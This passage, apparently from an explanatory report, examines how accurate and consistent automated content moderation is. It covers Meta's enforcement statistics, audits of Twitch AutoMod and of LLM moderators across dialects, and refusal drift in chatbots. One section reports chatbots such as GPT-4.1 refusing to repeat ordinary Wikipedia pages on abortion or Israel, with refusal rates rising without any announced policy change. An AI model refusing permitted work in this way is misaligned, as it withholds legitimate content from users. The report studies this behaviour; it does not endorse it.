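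User reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million, which did not fill the gap. Another weakness of relying on reports is that much of the audience has already seen the post, as Nextdoor's first trial illustrates. Platforms may also reject valid reports. In early 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram that it judged to break the rules, and Instagram removed 7%, according to Israel National News.

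Prevalence changed much less than removals did. Meta describes it as largely unchanged for most kinds of violation in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), though bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Removals can halve with little effect on prevalence if few people would have seen the posts, as with the Colombian police cartoon.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook is an exception. The figures and explanations below come from that report and four later ones from Meta: *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* and the latest enforcement report.

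| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Higher, no figure given | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers judge the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
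| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, and Meta attributes part of the early rise to its new approach. It is unclear how much of the total increase is real, because Meta changed its measurement during that period. Meta also says it will use AI tools to help measure prevalence in reports after March 2026, which may make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

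### A fourfold rise in threats

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. The study compared the six months before Meta's change with the six months after. Threats included calls for a politician's murder, assault or rape. Hate included slurs and harmful stereotypes about characteristics such as race or religion, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026).

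The number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing the counts by those totals gives a different picture:

| Type of comment | Before | After | Change in number | Change in share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | Unchanged |
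| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |

The number of abusive comments matters most to the politicians, who received four times as many threats regardless of what else people wrote to them. The share of comments that were abusive better indicates the effect of weaker moderation, because Meta's decision to recommend more political content probably accounts for part of the increase in comments. As a share of comments, threats and hate still became considerably more common, but bullying did not. This increase may have other causes, such as a change in the political mood or in who was commenting.

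CCDH used two OpenAI language models to classify the comments, and manual checks put their accuracy at about 79%. Ynetnews does not explain what this percentage measures. If 79% of the comments flagged in each period were really abusive, the counts are too high but the two periods can still be compared. If the models were right about 79% of all comments, the counts mean very little, because only about 1% of comments were flagged as abusive and false positives could easily outnumber correct flags.

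### Why both can be right

Meta replied that its own data showed the prevalence of hate speech to be stable throughout 2025. CCDH's findings do not contradict this, because the two organisations measured different things:

| | Meta | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | Views across the platform | Comments aimed at 100 politicians |
| What it reports | Share of views | Number of comments |
| What counts as hate | Whatever breaks Meta's rules at the time | Slurs and harmful stereotypes |

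Meta's measure is far too broad to show what happened to 100 people. CCDH counted about 29,000 more threats and hateful comments in the second six months than in the first. Meta says people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. Even at 100 billion a quarter, the extra comments would make up about one piece in 7 million. If each got an average number of views, Meta's prevalence figures would not change, because Meta rounds them to a hundredth of a percentage point.

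Meta's looser rules can also hide a real increase in views of hateful posts. Suppose five of every 10,000 views were of posts that broke the old rules on hate speech. If that number rises to seven, but the new rules allow the posts seen in two of those views, Meta reports 0.05% both times. The digital rights group SMEX makes this objection and argues that a small rise in reported prevalence may conceal a larger one. Meta could answer the objection by applying the old rules to a sample of recent posts and publishing the result.

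CCDH's sample has the opposite limitation. Members of Congress attract unusual amounts of abuse, so a rise in threats against them does not show that ordinary users encountered more.

Both organisations have an interest in the result. Meta is assessing a policy it chose, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse* asks the public to press the company to restore proactive enforcement before the 2026 midterm elections. A better test would count views of threats and hate in a random sample of comments to both politicians and ordinary users, using the same definition before and after the change, but only Meta has the viewing data to do this.

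## How often are automated decisions wrong, and whose posts are affected?

Meta publishes its own estimate of precision, but only for removals. According to its latest enforcement report, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. This covers decisions by both people and software, but software makes most of them. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) attributes 81% of the platform's removals of ordinary posts in the EU to automation.

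In late 2025, Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in a quarter. Both statements can be true, because one divides the mistakes by the number of removals and the other divides them by everything people posted:

share of content wrongly removed = share of content removed × (1 − precision)

Suppose people post 100,000 items and Meta removes 900 of them, 81 by mistake. The mistakes make up 9% of removals but only 0.08% of posts. The 9% figure matters more to a user whose post has been removed. The 0.08% figure is low mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of content, and at 100 billion posts a quarter it would still mean about 80 million mistakes.

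A quarterly average can also obscure a short rise in errors. In the last quarter of 2025, a software fault more than doubled false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". If nine removals in 100 are normally wrong, doubling the mistakes would mean 18 wrong removals for every 91 correct ones, a precision of 83%. Meta did not say in its announcement how long the fault lasted or how many posts it affected.

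### What the average leaves out

Precision does not measure violations that stay up. Users disputed more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech, and Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, overturned 70% of them, according to Courthouse News. People choose which refusals to dispute, so the rate for all refusals is probably lower.

The precision figure also excludes demotions, Meta's main response to misinformation. In the EU, Facebook demoted about 9 million posts as fact-checked misinformation in the first half of 2025, 78% of them automatically. If software attached a fact-check to the wrong post, the precision figure would not include the mistake.

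The average also combines different kinds of removal. Spam made up 46% of Facebook's removals in the EU in that period, and hateful conduct made up 4%. If the global mix is similar, Meta could be wrong in half of its hate speech removals and still report an average of 91%, provided it was right in about 93% of the others. A single average per platform doesn't show whether mistakes affect some languages or groups more than others. Most of the evidence on that comes from outside tests.

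### Twitch's chat filter

Streamers on Twitch can use a tool called AutoMod to hold back unwanted messages in their live chat. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it in streams that only the research team could see. One automated account sent messages, a second recorded what a viewer would have seen, and a third recorded what AutoMod had blocked and why. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four English-language research datasets, with the filters for discrimination and slurs on their strictest setting.

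AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful comments and blocked 16% of the harmless ones. The results for each collection were as follows:

| Collection | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real comments, mostly without slurs) | 6% | 3% |
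| All | 22% | 16% |

On the DynaHate dataset, AutoMod was no more likely to block a hateful comment than a harmless one. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it missed 94% of the hateful comments.

A further experiment suggests that this is because AutoMod relies on slurs and other sensitive phrases. The researchers took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of the groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110. They also had GPT-4o write harmless statements containing 20 sensitive phrases, such as ones that educate people or express pride. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these on a middle filter setting and 98.5% on the strictest, even though Twitch's rules allow people to use such words in an empowering way. Disguising the phrases cut detection from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the disguise.

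The 89.5% does not apply to ordinary chat, because the researchers picked phrases that were likely to trigger the filter. Even the 16% is probably too high, since some of the collections contain many harmless texts that resemble hate. The test ended in January 2025, and Twitch may have changed AutoMod since. But the slur experiment does not depend on how typical the messages were, because the comments were already hateful and the replacement words changed the filter's decision every time.

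### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested whether newer models can tell a slur from its affectionate use. They used 100 posts for each of three slurs (the n-word, one for gay men and one for women), and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers paired four models built for moderation with general models from the same family, and measured how well each identified reclaimed uses.

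| General model | Model built for moderation | Better at finding reclaimed uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | General, by a small margin |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama Guard 3 | Practically equal |
| Gemma 2 | ShieldGemma | Built for moderation |
| WildChat | WildGuard | General |

Building a model for moderation therefore gave no consistent advantage. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

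To see how far the models agreed with the annotators beyond what chance would produce, Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the model and the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on 50% of posts and a model agrees with the annotators on 60%, κ is 0.2. Across all three slurs, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the n-word, where the best score was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more often than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

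The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt only described the task. Llama Guard and WildGuard classify whether a text is harmful, which is a different task. Most of the models also date from 2024. These limitations are less likely to explain the poor result for the n-word, because the same models did better on the other two slurs under the same conditions.

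### Arabic, then and now

The best-known error rate in content moderation comes from a December 2020 Facebook document that the whistleblower Frances Haugen later leaked. According to EFF's summary, algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This most likely means that 77 of every 100 deletions were wrong (a precision of 23%), not that Facebook deleted 77% of harmless Arabic posts.

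A Facebook spokesperson said at the time that the figure was wrong, according to *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the mistakes to human moderators, most of them Moroccans who struggled with other dialects of Arabic, which has about 30. Moderators and software could both have contributed, since moderators' decisions can also be used to train software.

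EFF wrote in July 2026 that researchers in the region still report excessive removals, but it gave no new rate. More recent numbers come from tests of models that anyone can download. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, in eleven languages. They compared hateful statements without slurs or swearing with harmless statements that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it.

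The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3Guard-8B, a model designed to screen requests to chatbots, and a comparable measure for individual native speakers.

| Language | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | AUC | Native speakers |
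|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model flags little Hindi text of any kind, so it leaves Hindi speakers with the least protection. It also flags few of their harmless texts for the same reason, so someone who looked only at false positives would conclude that it treats them best.

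The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages was wider in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard than in a small version. AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average for the nine other languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

These models were not built to moderate social media. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that sells safety software, so they have a stake in showing that existing tools fall short. But the test sets are public, and native speakers found the same Arabic and Hindi texts much easier to judge.

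"Arabic" is also too broad a category. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) collected 24,051 harmful and harmless requests to chatbots in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. The best model trained on part of the collection had a macro-F1 of 0.85 in Moroccan Arabic and at least 0.95 in every other variety. The high Algerian and Palestinian scores are misleading, because all the harmless requests in those sets concerned adult content and none of the harmful ones did, so a model could succeed just by recognising the topic. Syrian is a fairer comparison with Moroccan, because in both sets the harmful and harmless requests cover many of the same topics. The model scored 0.96 in Syrian, which has more than twice as many examples in the collection as Moroccan.

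In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge them for sexism. Models did worst at detecting sexism in the Egyptian comments, and neither the mix of comments nor the strength of the dialect fully explained why.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modest dress and neutral debate about the roles of men and women. Small models trained on the annotators' judgements made the opposite mistake, missing sexism that was implied or phrased as advice. Their overall scores were fairly close, so a platform that compared only those scores would not know whether a model was more likely to remove religious users' posts or leave up sexist posts about women.

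### African American English

Research on dialect bias began with English. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found the same kind of bias that year in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

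At least one widely used model still appears to rate African American English as more toxic than Standard American English. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a free model trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. The test used 10,000 tweets that were probably in African American English and 10,000 that were probably in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. At almost any threshold, the model flagged more of the tweets in African American English.

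The result does not show how many of those flags were wrong, because Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Another model had predicted the dialects, and the two groups contained different messages, so one may have included more swearing or insults. A cleaner test would give the model the same message in both dialects. Ghimire ran a similar test for religion, using a single pair of sentences. "That Muslim guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.90, and the same sentence about a Christian scored 0.68. With a threshold of 0.70, a platform would flag only the first.

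Toxic-bert is an older model, and its developers now recommend a successor that Ghimire did not test, so the 2019 findings may no longer describe the systems large platforms use. But Chance and Chang's result for the n-word suggests that some language models also have trouble with language from Black communities.

### Why errors fall where they do

A lack of data is the most obvious cause. One of Sabadin and colleagues' five systems, a word list available in more than 50 languages, found nothing in the Hindi texts because they were written in Latin script and its Hindi entries were not. But a lack of data cannot fully explain the bias against African American English, since English has more training data than any other language.

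Errors can also come from the people who label the training data. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect. In later work, the researchers found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such judgements would make both mistakes.

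People who live in a country are not always suitable annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga at first recruited people by residence alone, and some of their judgements differed markedly from everyone else's. The researchers then required annotators to be citizens, to have been born in the country and to still live there. EFF cites a report by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate annotations in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili and attributed them partly to companies hiring few people who spoke those languages.

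A rule can also lead a system to focus on words instead of how they are used. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly mentions racial slurs but not their reclaimed use, so the model has no guidance on whether an affectionate use counts. Swearing causes fewer errors, as Perspective's HateCheck results showed, probably because training data contains so many harmless examples of it.

A single threshold can have very different effects in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier whose typical score for a harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.5 in both languages, it missed more of the hateful texts in French (54%, compared with 25% in Portuguese) and flagged more of the harmless ones in Portuguese (58%, compared with 42% in French).

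### Do the remedies work?

A platform could correct the difference between French and Portuguese by setting a separate threshold for each language, but this would not make the classifier better at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. In Arabic, Qwen3Guard-8B and another model, PolyGuard, both had an AUC of 0.59. Qwen3Guard flagged 29% of the harmless texts and missed 63% of the hateful ones, while PolyGuard flagged 69% and missed 16%. When a model separates texts this poorly, moving its threshold mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

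Separate thresholds are harder to apply to dialects because the platform would have to guess a user's dialect, which in the United States comes close to guessing their race. A higher threshold for posts in African American English would also leave up more abuse in that dialect, much of which may target other people who speak it.

Annotators from the community seem to help more. In Zaghouani and colleagues' study, the model trained on native speakers' examples scored 0.95, while four general models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each shown 14 examples, scored between 0.70 and 0.74. The trained model had an advantage because the teams that produced its training examples also wrote the test. A much simpler program that only counted words and fragments of words scored 0.93, so the test evidently required little understanding of context. Bazaid and Zubiaga's models also learned from native speakers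 but still missed implied sexism in real comments.

Members of a community also disagree with one another. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on the split between annotators instead of the majority verdict. The models matched the annotators more closely on disputed comments, but less closely on those where all three had agreed.

Giving a model more context has produced mixed results, depending on the kind of context:

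- **The name of the dialect.** Zaghouani and colleagues added it to the prompt. Three of the four general models scored the same as before on separating harmful from harmless requests, and the fourth fell from 0.74 to 0.70.
- **The annotators' definition.** GPT-5.6 Terra flagged fewer harmless comments when Bazaid and Zubiaga supplied their definition of sexism, but it still flagged too many.
- **Definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.** In Chance and Chang's audit, these improved the results of four models and worsened those of two. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it gave lower scores to both kinds of post. It flagged fewer reclaimed slurs but became more likely to miss abusive ones.

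All three give the model information about a language or a rule, but not about who wrote the post or to whom, which often determines whether a slur is affectionate. A platform has some of this information, such as the author's biography and earlier posts, but using it means analysing more of people's private lives, and anyone can claim in a biography to belong to a group.

### Coverage of 98% of people online

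Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and understand cultural nuance, regional code words and slang. Its example is a fake website for a sporting goods store, which the system recognised from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious address. That example has little to do with language. Meta also says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before using it, but it gives no accuracy figures for individual languages.

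A system can cover a language and still classify posts in it poorly. PolyGuard's 17 training languages include Arabic and Hindi, the two in which it did little better than guessing. The 98% could also include people whose second language is covered but whose first is not. For example, a Moroccan who speaks French would count as covered even if the systems could not read Moroccan Arabic.

To support its claim, Meta would have to publish the rates of both kinds of error for each language, from tests large enough to be reliable. Small tests exaggerate differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the test used 100 texts per language, the best and worst results would differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone. A test needs about 800 texts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that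 one language has an error rate of 15% when the others have 10%. Testing both kinds of error in 80 languages would therefore take about 128,000 texts, half of them hateful, and native speakers to judge them.

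## What would make automated moderation consistent?

People who call for consistent moderation may mean any of five things, and a system can meet one of these demands while failing another. For example, a system with equal error rates in every language can still decide differently on identical posts from two users.

| Demand | Test |
|---|---|
| The same post gets the same verdict every time | Submit one post 100 times and count the verdicts that differ |
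| Irrelevant edits change nothing | Add a stray comma and submit the post again |
| Like posts about different groups get like treatment | Replace only the name of the group |
| A rule means the same in every language, over time and after a model update | Submit a translation, or the same post a month later, under an unchanged rule |
| Famous and ordinary users face the same rule | Publish the same post from a celebrity's account and an unknown one, and compare the result and the time it takes |

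These tests do not measure accuracy. A program that never removes anything passes all five.

### Repeated runs and irrelevant edits

A trained classifier normally returns the same score for the same text until its developer changes it. Language models are less stable. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Meta researchers had nine models judge texts for qualities such as toxicity and safety. They repeated each request, added a random string of characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. The models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts, even though the substance stayed the same. The researchers had picked texts that models were likely to be uncertain about, so the rate for ordinary posts is probably lower.

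Small changes to the policy's punctuation or phrasing can also alter verdicts, as Palla and colleagues found with playlist requests.

A model's decisions vary most on borderline content. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested how often chatbots refused to repeat text from Wikipedia. This task differs from moderating users' posts but raises the same problem. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the history of abortion in all 100 attempts and never refused the page on skilled workers. It refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75 times.

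If a system removes a post with probability p on each run, two identical posts get different verdicts with this probability:

probability of different verdicts = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.75 the result is 37.5%, and at p = 0.99 it is only 2%. Running the model nine times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the 37.5% to about 9%, but would take nine times the computation. A platform could also store its first verdict and apply it to every copy. This would be perfectly consistent but would repeat any mistake, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon.

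### The same sentence about another group

Wang and Song also used 421 of HateCheck's sentence templates to compare how their four language models treated seven groups. Changing only the group altered the verdict on 0.9% of the hateful templates for the most consistent model and 10.5% for the least consistent, Hy4 Preview. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points.

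The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. They tended to treat "women like you" as a remark about one person, but the same phrase about trans people as an attack on a group. Hy4's explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates examined. Such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its verdicts, but they show that it justified them by different standards.

Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. It also made one model worse at recognising hatred of immigrants, whom the definition did not mention. That model may have applied the definition correctly, because the swap test is fair only between groups the rule is meant to protect equally.

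### Languages, time and updates

Average rates can hide differences between languages. Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same Wikipedia pages in English and in Chinese translation. It refused 2.5% of the English pages and 2.7% of the Chinese ones, but among China-related topics, it more often refused freedom of speech and liberalism in English, and the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule in Chinese. Differences between languages can be much larger for hate speech, as the results for Arabic and Hindi showed.

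Dai and colleagues repeated their requests every two weeks in the summer of 2025, using 3,121 pages on social issues, to track changes over time. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, though OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion.

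The percentages make the changes look larger than the counts do. GPT-5's rise came from two pages, and the researchers did not routinely repeat each request within a round, so chance could account for some of the changes. Their later repeated runs of GPT-4.1 on abortion pages support a real increase there but do not show what caused it.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate service that scores text for violations, did not change between public updates. But over the whole study, 92 pages received different verdicts from it at different times, presumably because the researchers had results from both an older and a newer version. A platform that relies on such a service can detect changes by running a fixed set of test posts before and after each update. With such a check, publishers would have seen when Perspective's scores changed.

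### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even retraining a model on the same data can change individual verdicts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained one toxicity classifier 40 times, varying only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model.

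At least two of the 35 model versions disagreed on 34% of the test texts, while pairs of versions disagreed on about 8% on average. The 8% figure better reflects what a user faces, because a platform usually replaces one model with another, and the 34% figure grows as researchers add more versions. Both are probably too high for ordinary posts, because several of the datasets were designed to be difficult.

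Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin. If a removal depended on a random seed, the person who wrote the post has no interpretation of the rule to dispute. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, and the models disagreed more often on texts that had divided human annotators. But the models also disagreed on some texts on which the annotators had been unanimous, so ambiguous language doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

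### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

The differences are larger between systems from different companies. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on 1,336,750 artificial English sentences about 125 groups. The researchers built each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", the name of a group, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group therefore appeared in the same sentences.

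Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The size of the disagreement depended on the target:

| Target | Highest average score | Lowest average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.943 | 0.417 | 0.526 |
| Christians | 0.970 | 0.588 | 0.382 |
| Asian people | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Black people, using the most severe slur | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.190 |

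The systems agreed most about groups defined by sexual orientation, gender and race, and least about those defined by education, interests or class. The standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

Different scores do not always mean different decisions, because services set different thresholds for flagging text. Mistral's service appeared to flag text scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's text scoring above 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag text that both scored at 0.5. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general language models no definition of hate speech. Much of the disagreement about "woke people" may therefore be about whether a political group deserves protection at all, which is for whoever writes the policy to decide.

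Moderation systems also differ in principle on slurs in friendly sentences. When a sentence praised Black people but used a racial slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude apparently treated the slur as decisive, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the praise. All the language models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact scores are out of date.

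### One policy, two readings

A shared written policy removes some of this disagreement, but not all of it. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the full version of Bluesky's policy and compared their choices among 11 labels, including "no moderation needed". On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the models' agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. With 11 labels, chance agreement under AC1 is at most 9%, so the models chose the same label for 78% to 80% of these posts and disagreed on about one in five. Agreement was higher on randomly chosen posts, most of which were plainly harmless.

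When Gemma and Qwen labeled a post differently, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. For posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Across rules, the two models' citation frequencies had a correlation of 0.82 when their labels matched and 0.58 when they didn't.

Two of the researchers then judged which model had supported its decision better. They preferred Gemma's support in 51% of the disagreements, which suggests that neither model's reading was clearly superior. But they could also answer "both" or "neither", so they did not necessarily prefer Qwen's support in the other 49%. Their preference was clearer in some cases. When Gemma called a post sexually suggestive and Qwen called it pornographic, they preferred Gemma's support 79% of the time.

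The two researchers also often disagreed with each other. On posts that were either rude or safe, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Someone has to decide what the policy means before better models can settle such cases.

### Famous users and cross-check

Meta's cross-check programme gives selected accounts an extra review before the company removes their posts. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 showed that it covered about 5.8 million users in 2020, including celebrities and politicians.

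A second review for users on the list is defensible, because wrongly removing a journalist's report deprives many readers of it. But it gives those users a better chance of a correct decision than everyone else. Suppose the first check wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts and the second restores four-fifths of those. Users on the list would lose 2% of their harmless posts and everyone else would lose 10%, although the same written rule applies to all of them.

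The Oversight Board criticised Meta's cross-check programme in December 2022, finding that it seemed designed more directly to serve business interests than to protect human rights, the purpose Meta had given for it. Reviews took more than five days on average, and posts that Meta had already identified as violations could stay up during that time, when they were likely to get the most views. The Board asked Meta to separate users who matter for human rights from commercial partners, hide serious suspected violations during review, and publicly mark some kinds of protected account.

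In March 2023 Meta agreed to most of the recommendations at least in part, but it refused to publicly mark the accounts on the cross-check list, so outsiders cannot easily compare how it treats listed and unlisted users. By then cross-check also had a second track, which could select posts by any user for extra review. In January 2025 Meta said it would more often require several reviewers to agree before removing content, which gives unlisted users a similar safeguard. It is unclear how the list operates now that language models handle much of the reviewing.

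### Rules and context

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation. The participants agreed that good moderation is both consistent and contextual, two aims that are in tension, and that companies fail to achieve it.

A platform could remove every post containing the word "cripples". This rule is easy to apply and gives the same result on every run, for every author. It would also remove a post in which a disabled woman uses the word to greet her friends. A moderator who considers the speaker would leave her post up but remove the same words posted by a stranger, which looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the two posts.

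A moderator that treats two speakers differently is consistent if the difference between them matters under the rule and counts the same way for everyone. A platform can test this by changing one detail of a case at a time. The verdict should stay the same when the detail is irrelevant, such as the name of the disability charity, and should change when the detail is relevant, such as who is speaking. The word ban passes the first test but fails the second, because it ignores who is speaking.

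Many platform rules also depend on what the author intended, but detection models typically make little attempt to capture intent, according to *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025). A platform could drop intent from its rules, which would make enforcement more uniform but punish more people who quote abuse to condemn it. If it keeps intent, some decisions will rest on guesses about what the author meant.

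Context can also make inconsistent decisions look justified. A model may classify a post about women as personal dislike but the same sentence about Muslims as an attack on a group. Auditors can detect this by swapping the group named in a post, but the more circumstances a rule allows a moderator to consider, the harder its decisions are to check. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, and an auditor would need examples of each to be sure that the moderator treats groups alike.

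It makes sense to limit contextual exceptions to a short published list, such as quotation, self-reference and news reporting. Some posts that deserve an exception will fall outside the list. A platform can send those to a human reviewer, and add an exception if the same kind of post keeps coming up.

### Would one model for every platform be fairer?

If every platform used the same model with the same policy and threshold, one site would not remove a post that another allowed. Auditors could concentrate on a single system, and small platforms would get the same quality of moderation as large ones. Protection for people attacked for their religion would not depend on which supplier their platform chose.

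The objection is that a mistake would follow a user everywhere. Gomez and colleagues use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for systems that gain this kind of excessive control over people's freedoms. Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 10% of a certain kind of harmless post:

| | Five models with unrelated errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong removals per post, across five platforms | 0.5 | 0.5 |
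| Posts removed from at least one platform | 41% | 10% |
| Posts removed from all five | 0.001% | 10% |

Platforms make the same number of mistakes whether they use separate models or share one. With separate models, many people lose a post somewhere but can almost always publish it elsewhere, whereas a shared model affects fewer people but blocks their posts on every platform. The shared model seems less fair to me, particularly if the mistakes affect the same communities each time.

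Real models do not err independently, however, so using several offers less protection than the table suggests. On one of Gomez and colleagues' datasets, the published model was right about 64% of the time. Two models of that accuracy with unrelated errors would disagree on about 46% of the texts, but pairs of retrained versions, which shared their training data, disagreed on only 9%. Wang and Song's four models were separate products, yet all four failed on the same examples 9.5 times as often as they would by chance. In many of these shared errors, the models classified abuse of individuals as hate speech, contrary to the test's labels.

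A shared model would also help people who want to evade moderation, since a wording that got past it on one platform would get past it on all of them. Platforms have good reasons to moderate differently. A support forum for cancer patients needs to allow pictures and words that a children's game does not. Blackwell argues that the search for universal solutions produces vague, Western-centred policies that marginalise other perspectives.

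The case for sharing is strongest where people hardly disagree about the verdict, as with known images of child abuse, and weakest for disputed speech. Platforms could instead share benchmarks, which would let users compare them without forcing every platform to make the same mistakes. Fasching and Lelkes recommend standard benchmarks, along with combining several models to reduce differences between groups. It is hard to tell how much platforms share now because Facebook, Instagram and X do not make clear which models they use, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

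## What must platforms disclose, and how can users contest a decision?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when they restrict a post, explain why, hear appeals and publish figures on how accurate their moderation tools are. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. EU law does not require platforms to name the models they use for moderation. The United States has no comparable federal law, and state laws on disclosure have faced constitutional challenges.

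### One demoted post

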